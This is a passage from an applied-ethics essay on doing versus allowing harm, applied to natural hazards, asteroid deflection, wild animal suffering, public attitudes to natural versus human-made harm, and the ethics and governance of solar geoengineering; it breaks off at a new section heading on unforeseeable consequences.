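Even if causing harm is worse than failing to prevent it, human-made harm isn't necessarily worse than equal natural harm. The distinction is between harm an agent causes and harm the agent fails to prevent, which includes harm caused by other people. Suppose a rescuer with one boat can go either to a village flooded by a burst dam or to one flooded by a storm. Whichever she chooses, she fails to prevent harm in the other, so the distinction gives her no reason to go to the dam's victims first.

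The company that built the dam is in a different position, because its own act created the danger. The philosopher Jason Hanna discusses someone who put poison in a teapot this morning and can still warn the man who will drink from it. If she can either warn him or save five strangers from drowning, Hanna thinks she must warn him. But if a stranger is unconscious on the only road, she may not run the stranger over to deliver a warning, even if five people are about to drink the poison. Failing to undo one's own past act seems to lie between doing harm and merely allowing it.

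Charlotte Unruh, a co-author of the encyclopedia entry, argues that climate change produces many such cases, because today's emitters can still limit the damage from their earlier emissions. A country with large past emissions has a stronger duty to protect a coast from flooding caused by the resulting sea-level rise than from an equal flood caused by an earthquake. The government of Tuvalu has no such reason to treat the two floods differently, because the Pacific island state has emitted almost nothing.

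### Holding back an ice age

Moore's ice-age case applies this to a world with no past wrong to repair, because people have already undone their own warming. They could resume emitting carbon dioxide if the planet then began to cool, or store more carbon if it drifted towards the heat of the Cretaceous, the last age of the dinosaurs. Moore says people are now effectively "signing off on" the climate, whatever they decide.

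The next ice age would be an emergency, but it isn't close. In 2016 Andrey Ganopolski and colleagues estimated that the present warm period would probably last another 50,000 years even without human emissions, and that moderate emissions would delay the next ice age by at least 100,000 years. A 2025 analysis by Stephen Barker and colleagues suggested that, without the emissions, the next ice age would have begun within about 10,000 years. At the coldest point of the last ice age, the planet was roughly 6 °C colder than in pre-industrial times, and ice covered most of Canada.

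Moore is right that doing nothing would be a choice. Bennett similarly says that only a muddle could make "I could have prevented it, but I did not" seem like "I had nothing to do with it". But choosing to allow a harm is still different from doing it. Canadians who lost their land to the ice could complain that nobody helped them. If industry kept the planet warm instead, islanders whose land would otherwise have stayed dry could complain that industry had flooded it. If doing harm is harder to justify than allowing it, each islander has a stronger complaint than each Canadian, although far more people might lose their homes to the ice.

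The case for intervening is also weaker because ice sheets take thousands of years to grow. Nobody would have to die under the ice, but whole countries would eventually have to move.

Suppose people remove their ancestors' carbon dioxide from the air, and an ice age follows. By McMahan's test, they merely allow the cold if they act before the ice would have started to grow, because the protection they remove hadn't yet begun to work. If they act later, they cause the cold, because the protection was already working without any effort. It is hard to believe that so much depends on the date. Whether people had settled in places that only the extra warmth made habitable seems more important.

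Moore suggests that humanity might do best to change along with the planet, and doesn't conclude that people should stop the ice. Moore thinks "planetary health" often just means conditions that suit human beings, and warns against a bias towards the climate people happen to know. Adapting is reasonable advice for a change that takes millennia, but it doesn't help with one that takes seconds.

### Moving an asteroid

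Almost nobody thinks people should let a dangerous asteroid hit the Earth. In 2013 an object about 20 metres across exploded over Chelyabinsk in Russia and injured around 1,500 people, mostly with broken glass. In 2022 NASA deliberately crashed a spacecraft into Dimorphos, a small asteroid that was no threat to the Earth, and shortened its orbit around a larger one by about half an hour. If the same method could save a city, failing to use it would be terrible, even though the deaths would have a natural cause. So people can have very strong duties to prevent natural harm. Deflection is also an easier case than the ice age because, if it works, nobody is worse off.

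An attempt to deflect an asteroid might only partly work, and move the impact from one populated place to another. Engineers deflect an asteroid by changing its speed slightly, which shifts the expected impact point along a narrow band until it is off the Earth. In February 2025 astronomers briefly estimated a 3.1 per cent chance that an asteroid called 2024 YR4 would hit the Earth in 2032, before further observations almost eliminated the risk. Its possible impact points lay along a band that ran across northern South America and Africa to South Asia, so a mission that failed halfway could have moved the impact from Lagos to Mumbai.

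This resembles the trolley problem, which grew out of one of Foot's examples. In Judith Jarvis Thomson's version, a bystander can turn a runaway trolley away from five people and towards one. Most people think this is permissible, which suggests that doing harm isn't always worse than allowing more of it. Thomson later changed her mind, arguing that a bystander who wouldn't turn the trolley on herself is not entitled to turn it on a stranger. Frances Kamm adds that if there were five people on each track, the bystander should leave the trolley alone. If harming were no worse than failing to help, either choice would be equally acceptable.

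On Kamm's reasoning, engineers may not simply redirect an asteroid from Lagos to a city of the same size, such as Mumbai, and the people of Mumbai would have a complaint against them that the people of Lagos would not have had against the asteroid. The best time to agree on a plan is before anyone knows where an asteroid will fall, when a good chance of deflecting it lowers everyone's risk.

### The suffering of wild animals

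Natural harm to animals is far more common than asteroid strikes. In the winter of 1981–82 an eye infection spread among the bighorn sheep of Yellowstone National Park. Blinded sheep starved or fell from cliffs, and more than half the herd died. Park officials decided not to treat them because the disease was natural, and Rolston defended the decision. The argument that people should help in such cases, when they can, goes roughly like this:

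1. Suffering is bad for the animal that suffers, whatever causes it.
2. People have a reason to prevent serious suffering if they can do so without causing comparable harm or bearing great costs.
3. Hunger, disease, parasites and predators cause wild animals a great deal of serious suffering.
4. So people have a reason to prevent some of it when they can do so on those terms.

The amount of suffering could be enormous. A female cod can lay millions of eggs, but in a stable population only about two of her offspring, on average, survive to breed. It is uncertain whether the larvae feel anything, so the total is uncertain, but a few clear cases, like the sheep, are enough for the argument.

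One reply is that people don't know enough to help. Singer wrote in *Animal Liberation* that, judging by humanity's record, large-scale attempts to change ecosystems would do far more harm than good. For example, the United States eradicated the screwworm fly, whose maggots eat the living flesh of mammals, by releasing sterilised males. The main aim was to protect cattle, but this also spared wild deer a horrible death. Deer numbers then rose in Texas, and some of the extra deer presumably starved. However, European governments have cleared rabies from foxes over much of the continent since the late 1970s by scattering vaccine in bait, with no sign of an ecological disaster. Ignorance is a reason to start small and watch what happens, and a strong reason not to remove predators.

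Another reply appeals to wild animals' independence. In *Zoopolis* (2011), Sue Donaldson and Will Kymlicka compare communities of wild animals to sovereign nations, which outsiders may help but shouldn't run. A critic can answer that nobody would defer to a human government under which most children died within weeks. Donaldson and Kymlicka think the comparison with a failed state is wrong, because wild animals are competent to live with the risks they normally face. That may be true of the species, but it doesn't help an individual that can't cope, such as a blind sheep. Independence is a better objection to permanent management than to vaccinating foxes, which can then live as they did before.

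In *Animal Ethics in Context* (2010), the British philosopher Clare Palmer argues that people generally have no duty to help wild animals unless they have made those animals vulnerable. Holmes Rolston reasoned similarly when he approved of treating Colorado's bighorns for lungworm, a parasite that had probably come from domestic sheep. People have a stronger duty to repair harm they caused than to prevent natural harm, but this doesn't show that they owe nothing to animals suffering from natural causes.

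The last reply is that the duty would demand too much. There are probably more than a hundred billion wild mammals and trillions of fish, so anyone who treated each one like the drowning child in Singer's pond example would have no time for anything else. Most people conclude that they should do something for distant children in need, though not everything. Woollard's limited permission to allow harm would work the same way. It would excuse people from protecting every fish in the ocean, but it would hardly excuse a park ranger from treating a sick sheep within reach when the right medicine was in the truck.

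McMahan argued in 2010 that if people could arrange for meat-eating species to die out gradually, without ecological upheaval, they would have a reason to do so. But sterilising wolves to spare elk would interfere with the wolves, and anyone who thinks wolves have negative rights needs a much stronger justification for sterilising them than for vaccinating foxes.

### How people judge the two kinds of harm

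Most people seem to mind human-made harm more than natural harm even when they have caused neither, so their judgements don't follow the distinction between doing and allowing harm. In four experiments in *Human and Nature‐Caused Hazards* (Siegrist and Sütterlin, 2014), people judged the same damage more harshly when humans had caused it. In one comparison, participants thought the deaths of the same number of birds were worse after an oil spill than after a natural event. People also judged nuclear power more negatively than solar power after reading identical information about their risks. The feelings a hazard aroused statistically accounted for the difference in how people judged its results.

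The effect extends to harm that people imagine suffering themselves. Rudski, Osei and colleagues (2011), in *Would you rather be injured by lightning or a downed power line?*, asked 185 people, mostly American students, to choose between natural and human-caused versions of ten equally severe misfortunes. In every case, more people preferred the natural version. For an electrical burn, 86 chose lightning, 28 chose the power line and 71 had no preference. For the evacuation of a town, 115 chose a volcano and nine chose a power plant accident.

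Some of these pairs are poorly matched. A dog bite and a stabbing may leave the same wound, but only the stabbing involves someone who meant to kill or injure. To check whether blame explained the preference for natural harm, Rudski and colleagues asked another 91 people how far each misfortune reflected the victim's or perpetrator's choices, and how much outrage it provoked. The preference remained after they adjusted for those ratings. But that analysis had only ten data points, one for each pair, so it is weak evidence against the blame explanation.

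People also differ in how much they dislike interference with nature. In four studies published in 2020, Raimi, Wolske and colleagues developed a short questionnaire to measure this aversion. High scorers were more opposed to geoengineering, genetically modified organisms, pesticides, cloning, gene therapy and nanoparticles. The scores also predicted donations to a cause that opposed such tampering, so they reflect behavior as well as survey answers. Some of these technologies may do no harm, so the aversion can't simply be a reaction to damage.

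If people trust what seems natural, describing a technology by natural analogy should make it more popular. To test this, Corner and Pidgeon (2014), in *Like artificial trees?*, showed 412 British adults one of two versions of a factsheet about geoengineering. One described an "artificial tree" that breathes in carbon dioxide, along with particles that imitate a volcano. The other described industrial machinery and the injection of aerosols. Support was slightly higher among those who read the first version, but the wording alone explained only about 1 per cent of the variation in support. The two groups did not differ significantly on a combination of three general measures of attitude.

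Adding three questions about people's views of nature, such as whether geoengineering is natural and whether humans should manipulate nature in this way, raised the explained share of the variation in support from 8 to 43 per cent. This doesn't show that the views caused the support, since people who already like a technology may be more willing to call it natural.

Later studies of the wording effect have had mixed results. Aseem Mahajan, Dustin Tingley and Gernot Wagner surveyed 1,000 Americans in 2016 and found that those who read about solar geoengineering as a natural process were no more supportive than those who read about it as artificial. *Public Response to Solar Geoengineering* (Bolsen, Palm and Luke, 2023) reports both findings without resolving the conflict. It also found that 87 per cent of 71 American news articles on the subject discussed its risks, usually as unknown or uncontrolled,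 so few people outside an experiment would read the volcano analogy without also reading about the risks.

A larger project supports the original finding for other technologies. Gonzalez-Coffin, Attari and colleagues (2026) asked 1,000 Americans about ten ways to limit climate change, including tree planting, carbon capture and nuclear power. Among both Democrats and Republicans, the perceived naturalness of a method predicted support better than its perceived risks or benefits. In a second study, people supported technologies more when researchers compared them to natural processes than to artificial ones. The effect was especially large among those most averse to tampering with nature. Nautilus' *How Our Attraction to Natural Fixes Can Stymie Climate Progress* (2026) reports that solar power benefited less than the others, perhaps because people already know it well.

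### Whether the pattern is a mistake

Siegrist and Sütterlin call the resulting decisions biased. If their participants were judging only how bad it was that the birds died, the criticism is fair, because a bird killed by a storm loses as much as one killed by an oil spill. But someone asked about an oil spill may also be judging the company, much as someone whose hand is trodden on in P. F. Strawson's example resents the contempt and not the pain. An experiment must separate these two judgments to show that people are making a mistake.

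Deterrence is another good reason to react differently to human-made harm, since a fine can change how an oil company maintains its tankers but has no effect on a storm. Human-made harm is also often unjust, because the people who profit from a risk are not those who suffer from it. These are reasons to punish and regulate polluters and to make them pay, but not to rescue birds harmed by a spill before birds harmed by a storm, unless the rescue would itself teach the polluter something.

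Other parts of the pattern are harder to defend. Many people prefer a natural medicine to an artificial one even after researchers tell them the two are chemically identical. Rudski and colleagues cite the psychologist Paul Rozin's finding that people like a natural product less when someone has altered it and then exactly reversed the alteration. Elliot might defend that reaction to a restored dune, but it is a strange reaction to food.

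The Association for Psychological Science's *Donate to Help?* describes research by Hanna Zagefka and colleagues, who found that people are less willing to give when humans caused a disaster. If dams burst because corrupt officials built them badly, the victims have lost as much as a storm's victims and have been wronged as well, so justice is no reason to send them less. Some donors may think that the officials should pay but, like the drowning child in Singer's pond example, the victims need help before anyone can make the officials pay.

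Experience of disasters doesn't seem to make people trust nature less. In a survey described in WashU Olin's *Natural disaster survivors still believe in nature’s benevolence* (2025), the 147 participants who said a disaster had affected them or a friend or relative believed in nature's benevolence slightly more than the others did, though the difference was not statistically significant. The question's definition of a disaster also included oil spills and poisoned water, so this is a poor test of how hurricanes affect people's faith in nature.

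Some critics argue that the whole distinction between doing and allowing comes from a similar quirk. Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky asked people to choose between treatments for a disease expected to kill 600. When the certain option was described as saving 200 people, 72 per cent chose it. When the same outcome was described as letting 400 die, 22 per cent did. On this view, doing harm may seem worse only because people see it as a loss and see failing to help as a missed gain. Kamm replies with the case of a driver who is taking five people to get an antidote to snake venom when one person blocks the road. All six stand to lose their lives, yet it still seems wrong to run the one over.

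Her example supports the rule against doing harm, but not a general preference for natural harm over harm caused by people. Radon, a radioactive gas that seeps from the ground into houses, causes about 21,000 lung cancer deaths a year in the United States, according to the US Environmental Protection Agency. Suppose a government can pay either for fans that clear radon from homes or for filters on a factory chimney, and each would save the same number of lives at the same cost. The government has no reason to value the factory's victims more than radon's. It can, however, make the factory pay for the filters and spend its own money on the fans.

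## Intended effects and side effects: the case of solar geoengineering

Sulphur in factory smoke forms fine particles that reflect sunlight and slightly cool the planet, so a factory that cleans up its smoke also reduces this cooling. The Royal Society's *Solar radiation modification* (2025), a briefing from Britain's national academy of sciences, estimates that human-made particles offset about a quarter of the warming from greenhouse gases. Solar geoengineering would produce the same kind of cooling deliberately. Many people who have never objected to the accidental cooling find the deliberate kind alarming, and philosophers disagree about whether the intention justifies their alarm.

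### How particles would cool the surface

Greenhouse gases warm the Earth by slowing the escape of heat into space. Reflecting sunlight reduces the heat that arrives but doesn't help it escape. Reflecting one or two per cent of the sunlight would roughly cancel the warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide.

The method scientists have studied most is stratospheric aerosol injection, in which aircraft would release sulphur dioxide about 20 kilometres up. The gas would turn into droplets of sulphuric acid, as it did after Pinatubo erupted. Rain washes smoke out of the lower air within days or weeks, but it doesn't rain in the stratosphere, so the droplets would stay there for a year or two. A tonne of sulphur therefore cools the planet far more from there than from a chimney.

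According to Lazard (2026), in *Planetary Power*, average temperatures could start to fall within months. Cutting emissions works much more slowly because the carbon dioxide already released will stay in the air for centuries. Aerosols would also probably cost far less than cutting emissions, according to Svoboda (2012), in *Is Aerosol Geoengineering Ethically Preferable to Other Climate Change Strategies?* Stephen Gardiner (2010), in *Is “Arming the Future” with Geoengineering Really the Lesser Evil?*, argues that such estimates cover only the delivery of the sulphur. He compares relying on them to deciding whether to have brain surgery by looking at the price of the knife.

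The Royal Society expects that, if countries acted together, the particles would on average reduce sea-level rise, wildfires and extreme rainfall. They would not stop the oceans from becoming more acidic, because they would not remove carbon dioxide, which dissolves in seawater and forms an acid. This makes it harder for corals and many shellfish to build their skeletons and shells, so people could still lose the reefs they rely on for fishing, tourism or protection from storms.

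The Royal Society concludes that the particles would also reduce rainfall worldwide, and by more than if lower greenhouse gas levels had produced the same cooling. Sunlight evaporates much of the water that later falls as rain, so less rain forms when less sunlight reaches the surface. The effects on particular regions are harder to predict. For some places, Lazard notes, climate models give conflicting results on whether rainfall would rise or fall. Much would depend on where the aircraft flew. If the particles cooled only the northern hemisphere, the belt of heavy tropical rain would shift south, and the Sahel, the dry region south of the Sahara, could lose much of its rain.

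The droplets could also damage the ozone layer. Chlorine left over from chlorofluorocarbons turns into more destructive forms on the droplets' surfaces. Paul Crutzen, who shared a Nobel Prize for work on ozone, thought the damage would be small at the doses he considered. The Royal Society still lists ozone among the uncertainties. Other kinds of particle might do less harm, but scientists know less about them because no volcanic eruption has shown their effects.

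### What a sudden stop would do

Aircraft would have to keep replacing the droplets, and unless people cut emissions, carbon dioxide would continue to build up. The Royal Society expects that if the flights stopped, the climate would return almost to its uncooled state within one to two decades. If the droplets had been offsetting 1 °C of warming, the rebound alone would warm the planet by 0.5 to 1 °C a decade, about two to four times the present rate. Gardiner thinks that if they had been offsetting 2 to 6 °C, stopping would probably be worse than never having started, because the change would come so fast.

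Svoboda lists war, terrorism and technical failure as possible causes of a sudden stop. In 2018 the researchers Andy Parker and Peter Irvine argued that such a stop is less likely than it sounds. The droplets would take months to thin out, and many countries would have the means and a strong motive to restart the flights. People could also end the programme safely by reducing the dose over decades.

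Both answers assume that somebody keeps the aircraft and the institutions going. Nobody could know at the start how long that would be necessary, because it would depend on how quickly later generations cut emissions and removed carbon dioxide. The Royal Society warns that it could be centuries. A generation that started a large programme would leave its descendants unable to stop it safely, just as the Dutch can't safely switch off their pumps.

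### Where research, business and bans stand in late 2026

Nobody has yet released enough particles to affect the climate, but the field is growing. In October 2026, more than 250 people from six continents met in Reykjavik for a three-day summit on deliberately changing the climate. Heatmap News' *Geoengineering’s Closed-Door Coming-Out Party in Iceland* (2026) describes a field emerging from obscurity but still deeply divided over money, governance and deployment. Research grants are fairly small. *Monthly Solar Geoengineering Updates (January'2026)* (2026) reports that one funder, Reflective, offered a total of $1.5 million in early 2026 for work on stratospheric aerosols.

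Private investors have put in much more. Stardust, a US-Israeli company, is developing its own reflective particles and hopes to sell its services to governments. It had raised 75 million dollars by September (Young, 2026, *Stardust has raised $75m to develop sunlight-reflecting particles*). In April it published a voluntary code of conduct that it had written itself. Critics complained that it still hadn't disclosed what the particles are made of (*Monthly Solar Geoengineering Updates (April'2026)*, 2026).

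Governments have agreed on very little about solar geoengineering. At the 2024 United Nations Environment Assembly, Switzerland weakened its proposed resolution until it called only for a voluntary collection of existing scientific information, then withdrew it when countries still couldn't agree, according to Legal Planet's *The global conversation about solar geoengineering just changed* (2024). An earlier resolution had also failed, and nobody proposed one at the next assembly in December 2025. In 2010, parties to the Convention on Biological Diversity, a treaty on protecting species and ecosystems, adopted a nonbinding decision that many people treat as a moratorium.

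Some governments have acted alone. Mexico announced a ban on experiments after an American start-up launched balloons of sulphur there and sold "cooling credits" for them (Heinrich Böll Foundation, 2024). Tennessee outlawed such releases in 2024, and Florida did so in 2025. India's official policy think tank instead set up a working group in 2026 to assess the risks and plan how to govern the technology, partly because of the country's heatwaves.

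More than 600 academics support an international non-use agreement on solar geoengineering. *Precaution Means Non-Use*, from the Solar Geoengineering Non-Use Agreement campaign, asks states not to fund the technology's development, allow outdoor experiments, grant patents, deploy what others have developed or support it as a policy option in international bodies. African environment ministers have called for such an agreement, and African states began talks about one in December 2025. In May 2026 the United Nations Environment Programme (UNEP) found that the science does not support solar geoengineering as a viable response to climate change, but it also recommended more research. The campaigners welcomed the finding but rejected the recommendation, because they think the worst risks are political and better models can't remove them.

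Campaigners and others also worry that a single state could act without asking anyone, since the technology is cheap. The Salata Institute's *Who could afford to geoengineer the planet?* (2026) reports a researcher's conclusion that rogue players are unlikely to take control of the Earth's temperature. This is somewhat reassuring about eccentric billionaires, but a small group of powerful states would not be rogue in the same sense.

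### Whether purpose makes it worse

Since 2020, international rules have required ships to burn fuel with much less sulphur. The cleaner air saves lives but also warms the planet slightly. Suppose a shipping company had asked permission to keep burning dirty fuel far out at sea to cool the planet. Its ships would have emitted exactly what they did in 2019, but by Keith's definition the company would have been geoengineering. It seems odd to think worse of the company for wanting to cool the planet than for not caring what its smoke did.

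Still, many people feel that anyone who sets out to change the climate takes on a heavier responsibility than someone who changes it by accident. In 2017 Preston tested this feeling with the doctrine of double effect, which goes back to Thomas Aquinas's discussion of killing in self-defence. The usual illustration compares two bomber pilots. One destroys an arms factory, knowing that some people who live nearby will die. The other bombs the same number of people in their homes to frighten the enemy into surrender. Defenders of the doctrine think the second pilot does something worse, because the deaths are part of the plan. According to the doctrine, an act with a harmful side effect may be permissible if it meets four conditions:

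1. The agent aims at a good end.
2. The means are morally acceptable in themselves.
3. The agent foresees the harm but does not intend it.
4. The good end is important enough to justify the harm.

Preston uses a modest version, in which meeting the conditions reduces the blame for a side effect without removing it. Burning fuel easily meets the first three. People burn it to heat homes, run hospitals and earn a living, lighting a fire is not wrong in itself, and nobody intends the resulting floods in places such as Bangladesh. The fourth condition is harder to meet, and becomes more so as people learn more about the harm. A family that escapes poverty by using a diesel pump can still meet it. The philosopher Henry Shue calls these "subsistence" emissions and contrasts them with "luxury" emissions, such as those from a private jet, which are much harder to defend.

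An engineer who releases particles also has a good aim, to reduce suffering by reducing warming. Preston leaves open whether the means are acceptable. If some region loses its rain as a result, the engineer didn't intend that. For the fourth condition, Preston simply assumes overwhelming evidence that the benefits will outweigh the harms. If so, the engineer is at least as well protected from blame as the person who burns the fuel.

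The phrase "on purpose" is ambiguous in this argument. Solar geoengineering would cool the planet on purpose, but the droughts would be a side effect. The doctrine of double effect counts against intending harm, and cooling an overheated planet is not a harm. Anyone who thinks deliberately changing the climate is wrong in itself therefore has to reject the means, under the second condition, and needs a separate argument for that.

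Preston goes further and suggests that the engineer may deserve less blame than the polluter. The harms from warming are already happening, while the harms from particles are uncertain. The engineer would also be acting under something like duress, because people would probably turn to particles only after other measures had failed. And preventing mass suffering is more urgent than most of the purposes for which rich people burn fuel.

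The last point is strong, but the others need qualifying. Uncertainty about how much harm an act will do can reduce blame, but uncertainty about who will suffer it can't. Someone who fires into a crowd isn't excused by not knowing whom the bullet will hit. The plea of duress conflicts with Preston's assumption, made to keep the comparison fair, that the engineer and the polluter are the same agent. A captain may be right to throw the passengers' luggage overboard in a storm, but the storm is a weaker excuse if he ignored the forecast.

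### Replies to Preston

One objection Preston anticipates is that the list of conditions should also include having no less harmful way to reach the same end. If governments could still prevent the suffering by cutting emissions and helping people adapt, the engineer could no longer appeal to the doctrine. This objection is serious as long as those alternatives are realistic.

Another objection relies on Philippa Foot's remark that anything very close to what people aim at counts as part of their aim. A geoengineer aims to change the climate, and the harm would also be a change in the climate, so perhaps the engineer intends both. A motorist's aim of getting to work, by contrast, has nothing to do with rainfall. But the closeness that matters is whether one effect can be separated from the other, not whether both are the same sort of thing. Explorers who blow up a man blocking the mouth of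 a cave can't claim that they intended only to clear the way, because blowing him up can't be separated from killing him. Worldwide cooling can be separated from a drought in the Sahel, since a different flight plan might produce one without the other. The objection is stronger for the general loss of rainfall, which follows from dimming the sunlight itself.

In *Calculating the Incalculable*, the geographer Mike Hulme (2017) doubts that people can measure the harms from the particles and from the warming and tell the two apart, as Preston's argument requires. If a monsoon failed five years after the flights began, the cause might be the particles, the greenhouse gases or chance. The Royal Society says that it could take decades to detect the particles' effects on temperature with confidence. Neither the farmers nor the engineers could prove whether the flights had caused the farmers' losses.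 This difficulty makes the fourth condition very hard to check, but it doesn't show that the harm would be intended.

Hulme also complains that Preston says little about how the harms would be distributed. A programme could do far more good than harm in total and still do most of its harm to subsistence farmers who had caused almost none of the warming. The fourth condition, as Preston states it, compares the size of the good with the size of the harm, regardless of whether the same people receive both.

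Sikina Jinnah and Douglas Bushey, who study environmental politics, replied that Preston had left politics out. His engineer could be an island state defending itself, a billionaire, a few of the largest polluters or a body acting for nearly every country. The particles would fall in the same way whoever authorised them, but people's complaints would depend on who did. A surgeon who operates without consent wrongs the patient even if the operation goes well, but the doctrine of double effect has no condition that covers consent. Farmers who lost their rain after their own government voted for the programme, with a promise of compensation, would have a weaker complaint than farmers who read about it afterwards.

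Authorisation can't settle everything, since governments sometimes agree to things that hurt their own people, and future generations can't vote. But a lack of authorisation explains much of the unease that people tend to attribute to intention. Someone who learns that a foreign government plans to reduce sunlight may mind the cooling much less than not being consulted.

### The presumption against interference

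An argument that deliberate cooling is wrong in itself would fill the gap in Preston's second condition. In an earlier paper, *Re-Thinking the Unthinkable* (2011), Preston finds one in environmental ethics. Natural processes produced everything that environmentalists value during the roughly 4.6 billion years before humans began making tools. Paul Taylor therefore proposed a duty not to manage natural systems, and Tom Regan a principle of "nonmeddling". Human-centred writers such as Bryan Norton also advise living within the planet's limits. Preston concludes that environmental ethics contains a strong presumption against engineering the climate. In 1996, Dale Jamieson had already called a similar presumption common sense.

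The history supports this presumption less than it seems to. People can value something without valuing the process that produced it, as a woman may love her grandchildren without being glad of the war in which she met their grandfather. The processes that produced whales and rainforests included the asteroid that killed the dinosaurs. A better reason for the presumption is that nobody understands these processes well, and billions of people depend on them.

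Preston thinks that the presumption can give way, and supports this with a thought experiment suggested by Ned Hettinger. Suppose that people had never released much greenhouse gas, but the planet was naturally warming as fast as it is now. Preston doubts that environmental ethicists would allow the droughts, famines and extinctions in order to leave natural processes undisturbed. He calls such a policy "ecofascism by omission", because it would value those processes above the lives of millions of people. Anyone who defends the presumption strictly would also have to accept the loss of polar bears and songbirds.

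One reviewer objected that Preston was begging the question against people who value natural systems above individuals. A few might accept the losses, but the general agreement about deflecting asteroids suggests that most would not. But the thought experiment addresses only the claim that interference is wrong in itself. Because it leaves out human guilt, it can't show what the people who caused the warming are permitted to do about it.

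Jamieson also set conditions under which deliberate climate change could be permissible. The project must be technically feasible, its consequences must be reliably predictable, and its result must be socially and economically preferable to the alternatives. Carrying it out must also not seriously and systematically violate important, well-founded ethical principles. The three principles he named were democratic decision-making, avoiding irreversible environmental change, and learning to live with nature.

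Stratospheric aerosols would probably meet the first condition. They currently fail the second because of uncertainty about regional rainfall, and no existing institution could meet the demand for a democratic decision. It is less clear whether they fail the test of irreversibility. The droplets disappear within two years, but a society that depended on them might not be able to stop releasing them.

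These are sensible demands, but they apply only to deliberate projects. Nobody had to show that the consequences of industrial emissions were predictable, or hold a vote about them. A known and dangerous side effect may therefore continue while the attempt to limit it has to wait for permission. Jamieson's third condition corrects for this a little, because the alternatives have to include the warming that would otherwise happen.

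### Choosing the lesser evil

Supporters of research rarely claim that geoengineering is a good thing. In 2006 Crutzen called cutting emissions "by far" the better course and considered hopes for it a pious wish. Gardiner reconstructs the argument that followed, which he calls the "Arm the Future" argument. In shortened form it runs:

1. Cutting emissions is by far the best response, but governments have made little progress and show little sign of changing.
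2. So people may one day have to choose between catastrophic warming and geoengineering.
3. Both are bad, but geoengineering is less bad, so they should then choose it.
4. They will be able to choose it only if serious research begins soon.
5. So serious research should begin now.

Gardiner doubts that the choice would be so simple. Research might help bring the emergency about by giving governments an excuse to delay. Since the emergency hasn't happened yet, people can also still work to prevent it, just as someone who expects toddlers to fall into a pond can build a wall instead of waiting to pull them out. Gardiner suggests a crash programme to develop cheap clean energy, a reserve of solar panels for emergency use and an international scheme for refugees. Solar panels have since become far cheaper than almost anyone expected in 2010, which supports his point that there were other options,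 but emissions have also kept rising.

Gardiner also compares the argument with one for preparing a family to survive the collapse of society. In that argument, warming may cause chaos, fighting would then be better than starving, and a family can't fight without training, so parents should take their children out of school and teach them combat. He thinks parents who devoted themselves to this now would be evading their responsibility to help prevent the collapse. The comparison is slightly unfair, since paying a few scientists to run climate models takes far less from other efforts than moving to a fortified camp.

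Gardiner's deeper objection is that choosing the lesser evil can be right and still leave a moral stain. In William Styron's novel *Sophie's Choice*, a mother at a Nazi camp has to choose which of her two children will live, or lose both. Some readers think she did nothing wrong and should feel no guilt. Others think she chose as well as anyone could, but that the choice still spoiled her life. On the second view, her choice is what Gardiner calls a "marring evil", one that is justified but counts seriously against the agent's life as a whole. Whether such evils exist is controversial. If they do, a government might commit one by releasing particles that cause a famine in a country the warming would have spared, even if the release saves more people elsewhere.

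This matters most for those who created the dilemma. Gardiner thinks that forcing others into a marring choice is a special wrong, worse than leaving them with merely unpleasant options. If people today keep emitting and leave their grandchildren to choose between catastrophe and solar geoengineering, funding research won't be enough to meet their obligations. They would owe their grandchildren better alternatives and compensation, and perhaps ought to bear some of the risk themselves. They would owe even more if they kept emitting partly because they knew someone else could clean up later.

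Preston accepts much of this but replies that it doesn't settle whether to deploy. Almost nobody recommends research on its own, and the scientific bodies that support it also call for deep cuts in emissions. Researchers who expect to use the technology within their own lifetimes aren't passing the risk to their grandchildren. Preston also suggests that emissions have already left the moral stain, and that geoengineering might be an attempt to make amends. That is true of someone who cuts emissions as fast as possible and uses particles to limit the remaining damage, but not of a government that uses them to keep its coal mines open.

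Christopher Freiman's *Picking Our Poison* defends geoengineering conditionally. If governments aren't going to cut emissions fast enough, geoengineering should be compared with the warming that will actually happen, not with rapid cuts, just as someone who has to drink one of two poisons should take the weaker. Gardiner could agree and still ask who is to blame for leaving only bad options. His objection is strongest as a judgement on the polluters and weakest as advice to a later government, or to a country like Bangladesh today, which did little to create the choice.

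The condition also needs care when the people who assert it can affect whether it holds. A minister in a country with large emissions can't treat the country's failure to cut them as a fact of nature, because that failure is partly the minister's own decision.

### Which objections also count against cutting emissions

Some objections to geoengineering would, if sound, rule out every response to climate change. Svoboda examines the argument that nobody should release particles because doing so would harm some people, which assumes that people should never do anything that would harm anyone. He answers that this rule would forbid doctors to give chemotherapy. It would also forbid every available climate policy, since each would leave some people worse off. That would leave only unchecked warming, which would harm far more people.

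The parallel is only partial. When Svoboda says that cutting emissions would result in harm, he mostly means that it can't prevent the damage from past emissions. That is failing to prevent harm, whereas particles that brought on a drought would be causing it. But cutting emissions also causes some harm directly. Miners lose their jobs, higher fuel prices hurt poor households, and closing coal plants removes sulphur that was masking some warming. So a ban on causing any harm would count against both policies, while the rule that harm needs a strong justification counts more heavily against the particles.

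| Objection to releasing particles | What it mainly concerns | Whether it counts against cutting emissions |
|---|---|---|
| People would be designing the climate | Intention | Hardly, since cuts reduce human influence |
| The harm is too close to the aim | Intention | Hardly, since job losses are a different kind of effect |
| Somebody would suffer | Harm in general | Yes |
| Nobody can predict all the results | Uncertainty | Partly, but lower emissions keep the climate closer to a familiar one |
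| Some regions could lose their rain | Justice | Partly, since the costs of cuts can also fall on the poor |
| Later generations might be unable to stop | Justice | No, since cuts leave them with more choices |
| The polluters would escape their debts | Justice | No, if the polluters make the cuts |
| A few states could decide for everyone | Consent | Much less, since a state can cut its own emissions |

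The objections about justice and consent distinguish solar geoengineering from emissions cuts most clearly. They don't depend on whether anyone intends to change the climate, so they also count against the present warming. That warming already damages harvests in some regions, burdens later generations and benefits many of those who caused it, and the people of Tuvalu never agreed to it.

Intention makes a practical difference to consent. Nobody could have asked the world's permission for global warming at the start, because it built up from billions of separate acts before most people knew about it. Releasing particles to cool the planet would have to be planned and funded in advance, so governments could ask the people affected before it began. Campaigners for the Solar Geoengineering Non-Use Agreement insist that consultation isn't enough, because it doesn't include a right to refuse.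 But if every country had that right, one country could block a programme that most of the others needed, leaving people exposed to heat they hadn't consented to.

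## Responsibility for consequences no one can foresee

Governments that wanted to cool the planet with particles could consult other countries first, but only about effects someone had foreseen, and large projects also have effects no one foresees. Saying "we didn't know" sometimes excuses the people responsible and sometimes adds to their blame.

### When ignorance is an excuse

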